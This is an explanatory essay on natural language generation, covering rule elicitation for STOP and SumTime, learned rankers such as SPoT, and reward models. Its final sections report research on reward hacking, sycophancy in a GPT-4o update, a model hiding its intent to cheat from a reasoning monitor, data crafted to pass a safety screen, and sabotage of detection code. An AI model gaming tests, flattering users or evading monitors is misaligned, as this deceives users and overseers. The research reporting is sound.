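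The team then showed letters to smokers and asked for comments. Many of the rules held up. For example, smokers generally liked a summary of the likes and dislikes they had reported about smoking. But the rules handled unusual smokers badly, and most smokers were probably unusual in some way. None of the experts had put medical details into their letters, but a few smokers would have liked some. The experts had also avoided frightening people, but some smokers thought a "brutal" letter would have worked better on them.

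The 30 sessions covered only 24 questionnaires, because two experts looked at six of them. Six questions on the first page, such as how many cigarettes someone smokes and how soon after waking, alone allow 384 combinations of answers. Many of these combinations could reasonably get the same letter, but 24 cases are too few to tell which.

Experts also disagreed. Some gave practical advice on how to stop smoking even to people who had no plans to do so, and others left it out. The evidence didn't settle the matter, so the team followed the most applicable theory it could find, Stages of Change, which holds that such advice is inappropriate for people who don't yet intend to stop. Comments from smokers in the clinical trial suggested that leaving the advice out was a mistake.

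Relying on one expert would not have removed the variation. Fifteen months after the original sessions, the team gave one expert two of the same questionnaires again. The new letters were different, and smokers preferred them. Like everyone else involved, the expert had apparently been learning how to do the task. *Knowledge Acquisition for Natural Language Generation* (2000), an earlier account of the work on STOP, concluded that such sessions were perhaps most useful as a source of insight and hypotheses, and that developers should also use other evidence before deciding on specific rules.

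### Copying what people wrote

SumTime's developers had 1,099 forecasts, so they could look for rules in the texts themselves. One of their first questions was how to write small numbers. They counted the forms used for each number and found that 5 was most often written "5", but 6 was most often written "06". Either style is acceptable, but a forecast that mixes them looks careless. The counts for each forecaster, F1 to F5, show where the inconsistency came from.

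| Forecaster | Wrote "5" | Wrote "05" | Wrote "6" | Wrote "06" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 7 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| F3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 364 |
| F4 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 154 |
| F5 | 122 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Not known | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| All | 133 | 49 | 135 | 531 |

Each forecaster was consistent. F3 and F4 always used the leading zero, and F2 and F5 never did. But F3 preferred even numbers and always gave a figure for light winds, where some colleagues would write "10 or less", so F3 wrote most of the sixes and hardly any of the fives. The majority rule therefore described a style that none of the five forecasters used. SumTime's developers made the leading zero a user setting. They could diagnose the problem only because they knew who had written each forecast, and many popular corpora at the time didn't identify the writers.

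Another rule from the corpus was wrong even though the statistics were sound. When the wind changed steadily through a whole forecast period, the forecasters often left out the time, writing "S 8-12 RISING TO 18-22" without adding "BY MIDNIGHT". They did this in 33% of such cases, while the next most common choice, "later", accounted for 14%. The developers programmed SumTime to leave the time out as well, but experts who saw the results said that forecasts should give the time, so that readers need not remember when the period ends.

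The forecasters had probably been in a hurry. New predictions kept arriving and customers wanted the latest, so a forecaster who wrote quickly could use fresher data. That may have made sense for a person, but a computer saves almost no time by leaving out two words. Reiter and colleagues considered such shortcuts a deeper problem than the variation between writers. A better choice of statistics can deal with leading zeros, but any method that learns what writers do will also learn the shortcuts they take for their own benefit, and the corpus doesn't record why they took them.

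This also limits what the comparison with the corpus can prove about wind speeds. Sripada and colleagues found that the content of SumTime's forecasts matched the human ones well in about 85% of cases, mostly on days with routine weather. Most of the mismatches came on days with more complex weather, when, the researchers believed, forecasters relied on an overview of the whole situation. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of good forecasts on complex days, when a rig most needs them. Even a perfect match would only show that SumTime wrote what a busy forecaster would have written.

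### Correcting the program's drafts

The experts who objected to the missing times did so during the fourth method, expert revision, in which developers showed experts generated texts and asked what they would change. An early STOP letter told smokers that there were lots of good reasons for stopping. An expert wanted the letter to emphasize that the smoker had personally ticked these reasons, and the phrase eventually became "It is encouraging that you have many good reasons for stopping". In SumTime, revision improved the forecasts for days when hardly anything happened.

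Experts disagreed less when correcting drafts than they did elsewhere. Reiter and colleagues suspected that people correcting a draft concentrate on the points they feel sure about, whereas someone writing from scratch has to decide everything. Revision by smokers was less successful. They knew little about the program, so one responded to a letter with a story about a daughter's tantrum. Most comments also came from educated, articulate people such as university students, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those comments applied to anyone else.

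Revision mostly produced small changes. An expert revising a letter will fix a sentence but is unlikely to propose a different kind of letter. One of STOP's experts later said that he might have suggested larger changes if the team had explained the program's reasoning to him. The researchers did not validate the experts' corrections separately, because at first they had thought of revision itself as a way to validate rules.

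They advised using the methods in sequence. Developers can build a prototype from rules that experts give them, use think-aloud sessions and corpus analysis to turn it into a full system, and then refine it through revision. The methods compensate for some of each other's weaknesses, since a corpus covers many more cases than an expert can discuss, and an expert can explain which habits in the corpus help the reader.

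### What does "by evening" mean?

SumTime also had to express times in words, because forecasters rarely gave the hour. Reiter and Sripada, in *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases*, tried to learn what each phrase meant by matching it with the simulation data. For the forecast "SSW 12-16 backing ESE 16-20 in the morning", the program looks for times when the simulation predicted a wind from about the east-southeast at 16 to 20 knots. It finds 18 knots at 0600 and 16 knots at 0900, and chooses 0600 because 18 is the middle of the range. So in this forecast, "in the morning" apparently means 0600.

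They matched 2,539 phrases in this way. The forecasters largely agreed on "by midday", which meant 1200 in 191 of 239 cases, but not on "by evening".

| Apparent meaning | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 30 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 13 | 77 |
| 2100 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 40 |
| Midnight | 2 | 9 | 80 | 5 | 14 | 110 |
| Other times | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 22 | 91 | 34 | 42 | 236 |

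F1 and F4 mostly used "by evening" to mean 1800, while F3 used it to mean midnight in 80 of 91 cases. When Reiter and Sripada tested the matching on phrases with an obvious meaning, such as "by midnight", it gave the wrong time in 14% of cases, but errors at that rate can't plausibly account for a difference as large as the one between F3 and F4. The season didn't explain it either. The same customers received forecasts from all five people, so "by evening" could mean times six hours apart depending on who was on duty, and customers couldn't tell from the phrase which time was meant.

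The most common meaning overall is midnight, but largely because F3 used the phrase so often. Sripada and colleagues also counted which phrase forecasters used most often for each time, and listed the results alongside the experts' suggestions and the phrases they finally chose.

| Time | Most common in the corpus | Suggested by experts | Used by SumTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0900 | by midday | during midday | by morning |
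| 1200 | by midday | around midday | by midday |
| 1500 | by mid afternoon | in mid afternoon | by mid afternoon |
| 1800 | by evening | in early evening | by early evening |
| 2100 | by evening | during night | by evening |
| 0000 | by late evening | around midnight | by midnight |

A program that followed the corpus column would use "by midday" for both 0900 and 1200, and "by evening" for both 1800 and 2100. The experts' suggestions don't solve this problem, since few people would call nine in the morning midday. The developers drew on both sources to choose the phrases in the final column, and gave each time its own phrase.

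People disagree about ordinary words outside weather forecasting too. Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, asked 21 postgraduates and academic staff which of several people "knows Java", a programming language. Everyone excluded a person who had only heard of it and included one who could write complex programs. But 13 of the 21 included someone who could only write programs with a single class, Java's basic unit of code, and five included someone who couldn't write a loop. In another part of the project, two experts described 38 patterns in the sensor readings of gas turbines, and their descriptions differed for every pattern. Both used the word "oscillation", but only one applied it to two irregular patterns.

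Choosing words by their expected value to the reader would be one response. If a reader will understand a word as intended with probability p, a correct reading brings a benefit B and a misreading costs C, then the word is worth

p × B − (1 − p) × C

and the program picks the word with the highest value. Reiter and Sripada thought that a developer might just about estimate p but probably could not calculate C, because nobody had a model of exactly what readers would do with the text. Their experts doubted that anyone could build one.

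They suggested some simpler precautions, such as avoiding words that readers may interpret differently, or adding information in case they do. If people disagree about which books count as red, "the thin red book" is safer than "the red book", even if colour alone should be enough. This is a practical reason for some of the redundancy that the Gricean maxims seemed to forbid. If readers see many of a program's texts, the program can also use a word in one fixed sense, which they should learn.

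Reiter, Sripada and colleagues built SumTime on these lines, as they describe in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (2005). It used consistent rules for turning data into words, and avoided words that people interpreted differently or that only a few forecasters used, such as "freshening", which only one forecaster used for a rising wind. The table shows that at least one version of the program kept "by evening", always to mean 2100. This removed the inconsistency, but a customer used to F3's forecasts would still have had to learn the new meaning.

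### Did readers prefer the result?

The team then asked 73 people who read marine forecasts to compare texts (Reiter 2017, *NLG Evaluation*). For each of five sets of weather data, the researchers prepared three versions of the forecast: the one a forecaster had issued, SumTime's own, and a hybrid in which SumTime's rules put the forecaster's content into words. Each reader saw two of the three versions and answered three questions about them. The hybrid let the team test SumTime's wording separately from its choice of facts.

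| Comparison and question | Preferred the computer's wording | Preferred the human text | No difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime or human: more appropriate? | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.021 |
| SumTime or human: more accurate? | 51% | 33% | 15% | 0.011 |
| SumTime or human: easier to read? | 41% | 36% | 23% | above 0.1 |
| Hybrid or human: more appropriate? | 38% | 28% | 34% | 0.1 |
| Hybrid or human: more accurate? | 45% | 36% | 19% | 0.1 |
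| Hybrid or human: easier to read? | 51% | 17% | 33% | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if readers had no preference, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, readers found SumTime's forecasts more appropriate and more accurate than the human ones, and the hybrids easier to read. Reiter and his colleagues thought this might be the first evaluation to show that generated texts were better than human-written ones, and Reiter reports that the finding has since been replicated.

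In the same lecture slides, Reiter advises researchers who test several hypotheses to lower the significance threshold in proportion. With six comparisons, it falls from 0.05 to about 0.008. Only the last row of the table then remains significant, so the evidence that SumTime's wording was easier to read is much stronger than the evidence that SumTime wrote better forecasts overall. One would also expect the advantage in wording from a program that used words consistently, but the comparison tested all its wording rules together and can't show how much the time phrases contributed.

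The human texts were not the best people could write. Reiter (2017) stresses that forecasters of varying skill had written them under heavy time pressure, and that nobody compared SumTime with top professionals who had unlimited time. The comparison also covered only five weather situations, which left out most kinds of unusual weather.

The study also didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. Readers said which text they thought was more accurate, and opinions can be a poor guide to usefulness. Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, cite an experiment by Law and others in neonatal intensive care, in which staff preferred graphs to written summaries but were more likely to choose the right treatment from the summaries. The explanation is uncertain, because the staff made these decisions away from the ward, without seeing the babies. Still, a crew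 could likewise prefer SumTime's forecasts without unloading its supply boats any more safely.

### Written specifications for language models

Companies that train language models now write down how they want the models to behave. OpenAI published its *Model Spec* in 2024 and has revised it several times. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users so that a model can tell which to follow when they conflict, and it separates rules that nobody may override from defaults that a user can change. It also gives examples of better and worse answers, much as an expert in a revision session would.

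In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. One of its examples is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics. Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person may learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs.

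The meteorologist's spreadsheet shows the appeal of explaining the reason for a rule. Its thresholds were questionable, but the reason behind them, the unloading of supply boats, was sound. SumTime could apply a threshold but couldn't use the reason for it. A language model can take the reason into account, and may recognize when following the rule would defeat its purpose. Explanations can also show why forecasters wrote as they did, which the forecast corpus did not.

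Many of the old difficulties remain. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts and gaps in model specifications. They generated requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as business effectiveness and social equity, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In more than 70,000 cases, the models' answers differed substantially in the values they favoured. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against the *Model Spec*. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common on the requests that produced the most disagreement. Some of these requests exposed contradictory principles, and others exposed ambiguous wording.

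This closely resembles what happened in Aberdeen. Experts there wrote different letters to the same smoker, and similarly, the three language models that judged compliance with the *Model Spec* agreed only moderately. The meteorologist's stated rule differed from forecasters' practice, just as a model's behaviour can differ from a specification that its developer wrote. People writing a specification also have to work from the cases they can think of. They can consider far more than 24 cases, but a general assistant is used for many subjects besides smoking.

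The comparison is limited because a written rule controlled SumTime's output more directly than a specification controls a language model's. SumTime's developers could assign "by evening" to 2100, and every later forecast used the phrase in that sense. People writing a specification can't fix the meaning of "harmful" this way. They can add a definition, but the model has to interpret the words of the definition too, using what it learned from millions of writers who disagreed about them. Changing the specification also doesn't by itself change the model, which must learn the new version in training or receive it in a prompt, and may follow it only some of the time.

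A language model interprets its instructions, which makes gaps in them less damaging in one respect. STOP had no rule for a smoker who wanted a brutal letter, so it sent an encouraging one. A language model can write the harsher letter if the smoker asks for it. But developers could read STOP's rules to find out what it would do in a case they had forgotten. A language model fills the gap with a judgement that nobody specified, and developers have to test the model to discover it.

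Comparing several models is a reasonable way to look for such gaps, just as comparing five forecasters revealed the trouble with "by evening". It works less well for habits the models share. When the wind changed steadily, the forecasters most often left out the time, and the developers learned this was a mistake only when they asked someone who was thinking about the reader.

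## What happened when generators learned from human ratings?

SumTime's rules took a lot of work to write. *Probabilistic Generation of Weather Forecast Texts* (Belz, 2007) reports the team's rough estimate: 12 person-months on choosing words and building sentences, and another 24 on tasks such as consulting experts, which also helped other parts of the program. Belz thought that most of the time in such projects goes into choosing between alternatives. Listing the ways forecasters describe a rising wind is fairly easy, but saying when each is best is much harder. A developer could therefore write only the list and let the program learn how to choose. Researchers tried this well before neural generation, first with statistics from texts people had written and soon afterwards with people's ratings of a program's output.

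### Letting word counts choose

Realizers such as KPML needed more grammatical detail in their input than most applications could supply. *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge* (Langkilde and Knight, 1998) described Nitrogen, a generator that accepts incomplete input. If the input doesn't specify a verb's tense or whether a noun is plural, Nitrogen produces all the possibilities and packs them into a lattice, a network of words in which every path from start to finish is a candidate sentence. Its rules are deliberately loose. For example, they produce both "photos" and "photoes" as plurals of "photo", and the next stage has to discard the wrong one.

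That stage scores each path with an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it. Nitrogen's used only one preceding word:

P(w₁ | start) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(end | wₙ)

Langkilde and Knight's generator, Nitrogen, scored candidate sentences using counts of words and word pairs from two years of the *Wall Street Journal*. *The Practical Value of N-Grams in Generation* gives the example of an input meaning that the speaker is unable to betray some people's trust. The lattice for this input has about 155,000 paths, each a candidate sentence. A random path reads "Betrayal of an trust of them by me is not having a feasibility", but the highest-scoring one reads "I cannot betray their trust." Nitrogen had no rule for subject-verb agreement, but the counts were usually enough to get it right, since the newspaper contained "I am" 2,797 times, "I are" 47 times and "I is" 14 times.

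Nitrogen turned another input into "Visitors who came in Japan admire Mount Fuji." It chose "in" because the newspaper had "in Japan" far more often than "to Japan" (5,413 to 1,196), which outweighed the smaller difference between "came to" and "came in" (2,443 to 1,498). "Came to Japan" occurred seven times and "came in Japan" never, but Nitrogen didn't count sequences of three words. It also got "admire" right by luck. None of the relevant word pairs appeared in the newspaper, so Nitrogen compared the frequencies of single words, and "admire" is more common than "admires". With more data, it might well have made the verb agree with "Japan".

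### Learning probabilities for rules

Belz's framework, pCRU, attached probabilities to the generator's own rules instead of to word pairs. For wind forecasts, Belz wrote rules, partly with automatic help, that covered the variety in SumTime's corpus without preferring any variant. The rules allowed about 1.6 × 10³¹ texts for the most complex input. The program then worked out which sequences of rules could have produced each human forecast, and counted how often each rule appeared in these sequences. A rule's probability is its count divided by the total count for all the rules that could have applied at the same point. For example, the rules offered seven phrases for introducing the speed of gusts. In figures from *Automatic Generation of Weather Forecast Texts Using Comprehensive Probabilistic Generation-Space Models*, plain "gusts" received 86% of the probability, "with gusts to" received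 9%, and the other five shared the rest.

Experienced readers of marine forecasts rated the results in two experiments. All the programs received the content ready-made, so the test covered only wording.

| Source of the wording | Overall quality, 0–5 (9 readers) | Language quality, 1–7 (14 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| SumTime's hand-written rules | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| pCRU, always the most probable rule | 3.59 | 4.79 |
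| pCRU, rules drawn at random by probability | 3.22 | 4.54 |
| Human forecasts from the corpus | 3.22 | 4.50 |
| Another human forecaster | 3.03 | not included |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between pCRU and SumTime, or between pCRU and the human forecasters. Belz argued that the two experiments together are some evidence that readers thought the best version of pCRU better than the human texts, which forecasters had written as part of their job, as in the earlier SumTime study. The saving in labour is clearer. Belz built the pCRU generators in less than a month and estimated that matching SumTime's other features, such as wave forecasts, would take two more months.

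pCRU could also search for the most probable sequence of rules as a whole, instead of taking the most probable rule at each step. This finds outputs with higher scores, but the forecasts were worse. Their average length was 7.5 words, against 11.3 in the corpus. Where a forecaster had written that the wind would be "gradually backing SSE then falling variable 4-8 by late evening", the search produced "backing SSE variable 4-8 later". A probability is at most one, so each additional choice can only lower the product, and a thorough search finds the texts that leave things out. Belz, in *Statistical Generation*, had already objected to this bias in n-gram models, since equally good texts can differ greatly in length. The score was useful as long as the program didn't pursue it too thoroughly.

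### SPoT: learning from ratings

A generator that learns by counting what people write also copies their habits, good or bad, and needs a suitable collection of texts. No such collection existed for AMELIA, AT&T's telephone system for travel planning. AMELIA often misheard callers, so it repeated what it thought they had said while asking its next question, which people rarely do with each other. In *SPoT*, Walker, Rambow and Rogati (2001) therefore trained a sentence planner on human ratings.

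Suppose a caller wants to fly from Newark to Dallas on September 1. AMELIA has five goals for its next turn: to confirm the two cities, the month and the day, and to ask for the time. SPoT starts with a simple clause for each goal and combines them at random, using operations such as these:

| Operation | Clauses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merge (same verb) | You are flying on September 1. You are flying to Dallas. | You are flying to Dallas on September 1. |
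| Soft merge (related verbs) | You are departing from Newark. You are heading to Dallas. | You are flying from Newark to Dallas. |
| Relative clause | Your plane departs at noon. Your plane lands at three. | Your plane, which departs at noon, lands at three. |
| Period | You are departing from Newark. You are heading to Dallas. | The two sentences, unchanged |

The designers weighted the draw so that merging is more likely than simply listing sentences. If an operation can't apply, SPoT discards that plan. It keeps up to 20 different plans for each turn. Walker and colleagues obtained 1,868 candidates from 100 turns in 25 real dialogues.

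Two judges then rated every candidate from 1 to 5 for whether it was easy to understand, well formed and appropriate to the dialogue. The 2001 paper calls them experts, and *Training a sentence planner for spoken dialogue using boosting* (Walker, Rambow and Rogati, 2002) identifies them as Walker and Rambow themselves. The researchers averaged each candidate's two ratings, then formed pairs (x, y) of candidates for the same turn, where x has the higher average. Twenty candidates give 190 pairs, or fewer if some are tied.

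To score a candidate, SPoT uses 3,291 features, most of which count patterns in its sentence plan or its grammatical structure. Each indicator h(x) is 1 if a count reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. The score is a weighted sum:

F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … + αₘhₘ(x)

The learning algorithm, RankBoost, looks for weights that make this total small:

Loss = sum over all pairs (x, y) of exp(−(F(x) − F(y)))

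Every weight starts at zero. RankBoost repeatedly adjusts the single weight whose change would reduce the loss most, so most weights stay at zero and people can read the rest. One learned rule subtracts 0.85 from the score of any candidate with at least two pronouns, and another subtracts a further 0.34 if there are at least three. The count includes unspoken subjects, such as the "you" implied by "Leaving in September." The table shows how these two rules affect three candidates for the Dallas call, along with the candidates' final scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

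| Candidate | Pronouns | Effect of the two rules | Judges' rating | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question containing the date and both cities | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.85 |
| "Leaving on September the 1st", then a question with both cities | 2 | −0.85 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Month and day in separate sentences, then "What time would you, traveling from Newark to Dallas, like to leave?" | 4 | −1.19 | 2 | 0.39 |

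On turns it had not seen in training, SPoT chose candidates with an average rating of 4.56, compared with 4.82 for the best available candidates and 2.76 for random choices. This showed only that SPoT had learned the two judges' taste, so Walker's team also asked 60 colleagues outside the project to rate 20 turns from five dialogues.

| System | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AMELIA's hand-written templates | 3.94 |
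| SPoT | 3.88 |
| The candidate that the two judges had rated highest | 3.76 |
| Two rule-based planners | 3.50 and 3.38 |
| One sentence for each goal | 3.01 |
| Random combination | 2.66 |

The ratings of SPoT's output were not significantly different from those of the templates, which developers had refined over about 18 months. Collecting the training ratings took three person-days, though building SPoT took longer. SPoT's lead over the rule-based planners is less impressive because Walker and colleagues wrote those planners as comparisons and did little to tune them for travel. The raters read transcripts and weren't trying to book flights themselves.

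Most importantly, SPoT could choose only among candidates that rules had built. Every candidate expressed all five goals and, barring bugs, nothing else, so ratings could not lead SPoT to leave out the date or invent a flight. If RankBoost had learned to favor relative clauses too heavily, callers would have heard clumsy questions, but about the right cities. SPoT could also never do better than the best candidate supplied, but for 97% of the turns at least one candidate was rated 4 or higher.

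### From SPoT's loss to a reward model's

A modern reward model also learns from pairs. If r is its score and raters preferred x to y, the usual loss for that pair is

−log σ(r(x) − r(y)) = log(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This treats σ(r(x) − r(y)) as the probability that a rater prefers x. Both losses depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Both also ignore how strongly people felt, since a 5 against a 1 counts as one pair, just like a 3 against a 2.5. The difference appears when the model gets a pair wrong.

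| Score of the preferred text minus score of the other | SPoT's exponential loss | Reward model's logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| −5 | 148 | 5.0 |

For badly misordered pairs, SPoT's exponential loss grows exponentially with the score gap, while the logistic loss grows roughly linearly. One careless rating can therefore distort SPoT's weights much more than it would with the logistic loss. That mattered little with two diligent judges, but would matter with thousands of hurried ones. If three quarters of raters prefer x, the logistic loss is lowest at a score gap of log 3, about 1.1, and the exponential loss at half that, so both rank x higher.

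SPoT and reward models differ more in their features and in how their scores are used than in the formula. SPoT's designers defined its features, and anyone could read the weights. A reward model is usually a large neural network that learns its own features from the text, so it can respond to qualities that a count of pronouns would not capture, such as tone or apparent expertise. It may also respond to length or flattery without anyone having decided that it should. SPoT used its score only to select a plan, whereas developers often use a reward model's score to change the generator.

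### Whose ratings?

SPoT's successor, SPaRKy, planned sentences for MATCH, a system that recommended restaurants in New York. *Individual and Domain Adaptation in Sentence Planning for Dialogue* (Walker, Stent and colleagues, 2007) used SPaRKy to train separate rankers for two people, A and B, who were again the first two authors. Each rated 600 recommendations. The table shows the share of pairs that each ranker ordered wrongly. Guessing would give 0.50.

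| Tested on | A's ranker | B's ranker | Ranker trained on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ratings | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| B's ratings | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Average ratings | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

For recommendations, a ranker trained on one person's ratings predicted the other's no better than guessing, because the two had different preferences. The learned rules show that B wanted the main claim first, that the restaurant had the best overall quality, and liked facts joined with "and". A disliked those long joined sentences and wanted to hear about the food first. A rated two versions of a recommendation for one Thai restaurant 4 and 2, and B rated them 3 and 5. Both versions average 3.5, so the ranker trained on average ratings learned nothing from this pair, although neither person rated the versions equally.

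Ratings from two researchers can't show how common such conflicts are, and A and B disagreed much less about comparisons between restaurants. Reward models also can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the raters prefer x and half prefer y, the logistic loss is lowest when the scores are equal, as it would be if no rater had a preference. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, and some is probably taste. Walker and colleagues could separate the two because they knew who had given each rating, and they estimated that about 120 rated examples would be enough for a fairly accurate personal ranker. In an assistant, however, a personal ranker may favor responses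 that tell the person they are right, because the person may like hearing that.

### Turning ratings into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program takes a series of actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used this method to train a telephone system for email. The reward came from PARADISE, a method that fits a formula to predict users' satisfaction from features of a dialogue, such as whether they completed the task. After 219 training dialogues, the learned policy did significantly better with six new users than the exploratory policy used to collect the training data. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) describes the later use of such satisfaction formulas as rewards.

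Rieser and Lemon, in *Natural Language Generation as Planning Under Uncertainty for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2009), took the idea into generation. Their program had to present restaurants by summarizing the options, comparing them, recommending one, or doing several of these in turn. They fitted a formula to 512 ratings by people who had listened to such presentations:

score = 0.775 × (number of facts) − 0.301 × (number of sentences)

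So listeners liked presentations that gave many facts in few sentences. The formula explained only about a third of the variation in the ratings. Applying it to the average presentation of each kind shows a problem.

| Presentation | Facts | Sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2.07 | 1.56 | 1.13 |
| Comparison | 3.2 | 5.5 | 0.82 |
| Recommendation | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.81 |

All three scores are positive, so the formula's best plan is always to give all three presentations. It even puts summaries first, although listeners had rated them lowest. Those listeners had not heard all three in a row. In other data, ratings fell once a presentation reached six facts, a limit that a linear formula can't express.

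Rieser and Lemon noticed this and added a second part to the reward by hand. It gave 100 points if a simulated user was likely to do what the system wanted, such as choosing a restaurant, and subtracted 100 if the user was likely to give up. They also set the simulated user's behaviour by hand, with a 60% chance of giving up after a wordy presentation. The learned policy began with a summary or a comparison and stopped once the user seemed ready to choose. Its average reward was 310.8, compared with 229.3 for always giving all three presentations. But the test used the same reward and simulated user as the training, so it shows that the policy had learned to score well, not whether real diners would have been happier.

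Even a badly wrong reward could have done little damage here. The policy had four possible actions, one of which was to stop.

### When the candidates are all possible texts

Neural generators removed that protection because they can in principle write any text, including false or manipulative text. *Adaptive Natural Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists systems that learned from human feedback in translation, summarization and open conversation between 2018 and 2020, and the main assistants were later trained this way too. If the reward model overrates some false or manipulative text, training can lead the language model to produce it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, and over-optimization when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

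How far this goes depends on the method. If a program samples 20 texts from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score, no text can become more than 20 times as likely as it was. A flawed text that the model would write once in a million tries remains very rare. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each round makes high-scoring texts more common in the next. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

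reward = r(text) − β × log(P_new(text) / P_old(text))

With this penalty, the best possible policy gives each text a probability proportional to P_old × exp(r/β). If the reward model mistakenly scores one text 10β above another, the policy's odds of producing it rather than the other still rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimized texts against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Belz's search for the most probable forecast had failed in a similar way, though its worst outcome was a forecast that was too short.

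In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had released the update after users in a trial liked it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

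Replacing raters with automatic tests doesn't remove the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks by rewarding it when its code passed the tests. The model sometimes learned to make the program exit before the tests could fail. A second model could often catch this by reading the first model's written reasoning. But when the researchers also penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the first model learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down.

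A screen can fail in the same way if a model gets enough attempts to pass it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen and eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. This was a deliberate stress test, so it shows that such data can exist, but not that ordinary training produces it.

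Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, drew a much more alarming conclusion at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *Forbes Australia*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The experiments above support the part about grading. The takeover itself is a forecast, which depends on whether a model that learns to cheat on tests will also misbehave when it isn't being tested.

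In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more deceptive in unrelated evaluations. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model kept cheating. The wider misbehaviour therefore came more from what the model had learned about the kind of behaviour being rewarded than from the reward itself.

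## Do neural generators still need a plan?

Unlike SPoT, an end-to-end generator has no separate stages and can drop the date from a question. Its training determines what it is likely to mention or leave out. From 2017 onwards, researchers measured the resulting errors, and some restored the separate stages.

### What end-to-end generators lost

In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) introduced RotoWire, a collection of about 4,900 professionally written basketball reports, each paired with the game's statistics. On average, a game has 628 records and a report has 337 words, so a generator must leave out most of the data. They trained several neural models on the collection and compared them with a simple template program that wrote a sentence about the result, one about each of the six top scorers, and a closing sentence.

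"Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation" checked generated basketball reports by training another network to extract claims such as "Miami Heat, 95 points" and looking up each claim in the game data.

| Measure | Template | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims that match the data | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Correct claims per report | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| Share of the human writer's facts included | 64.7% | 27.2% |
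| BLEU (overlap in wording with the human report) | 6.8 | 14.5 |

The neural model scored twice as high on BLEU, the usual measure at the time. It had learned sportswriters' phrasing, such as "19 percent from deep" for a team's long-range shooting. But the same generated report included the claim that "the Rockets were able to out-rebound the Rockets", by 49 to 49, and described the Rockets winning in front of a home crowd, although they had lost the game.

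The template's 99.3% also overstates its accuracy. Its closing sentence always had one team playing the Dallas Mavericks at home next and the other traveling to play the Bulls, whatever the real schedule was. The extractor mostly looked for names paired with numbers, so it probably never counted this error. Rule-based systems can hallucinate too, but anyone who read two of the template's reports would notice the same games in both.

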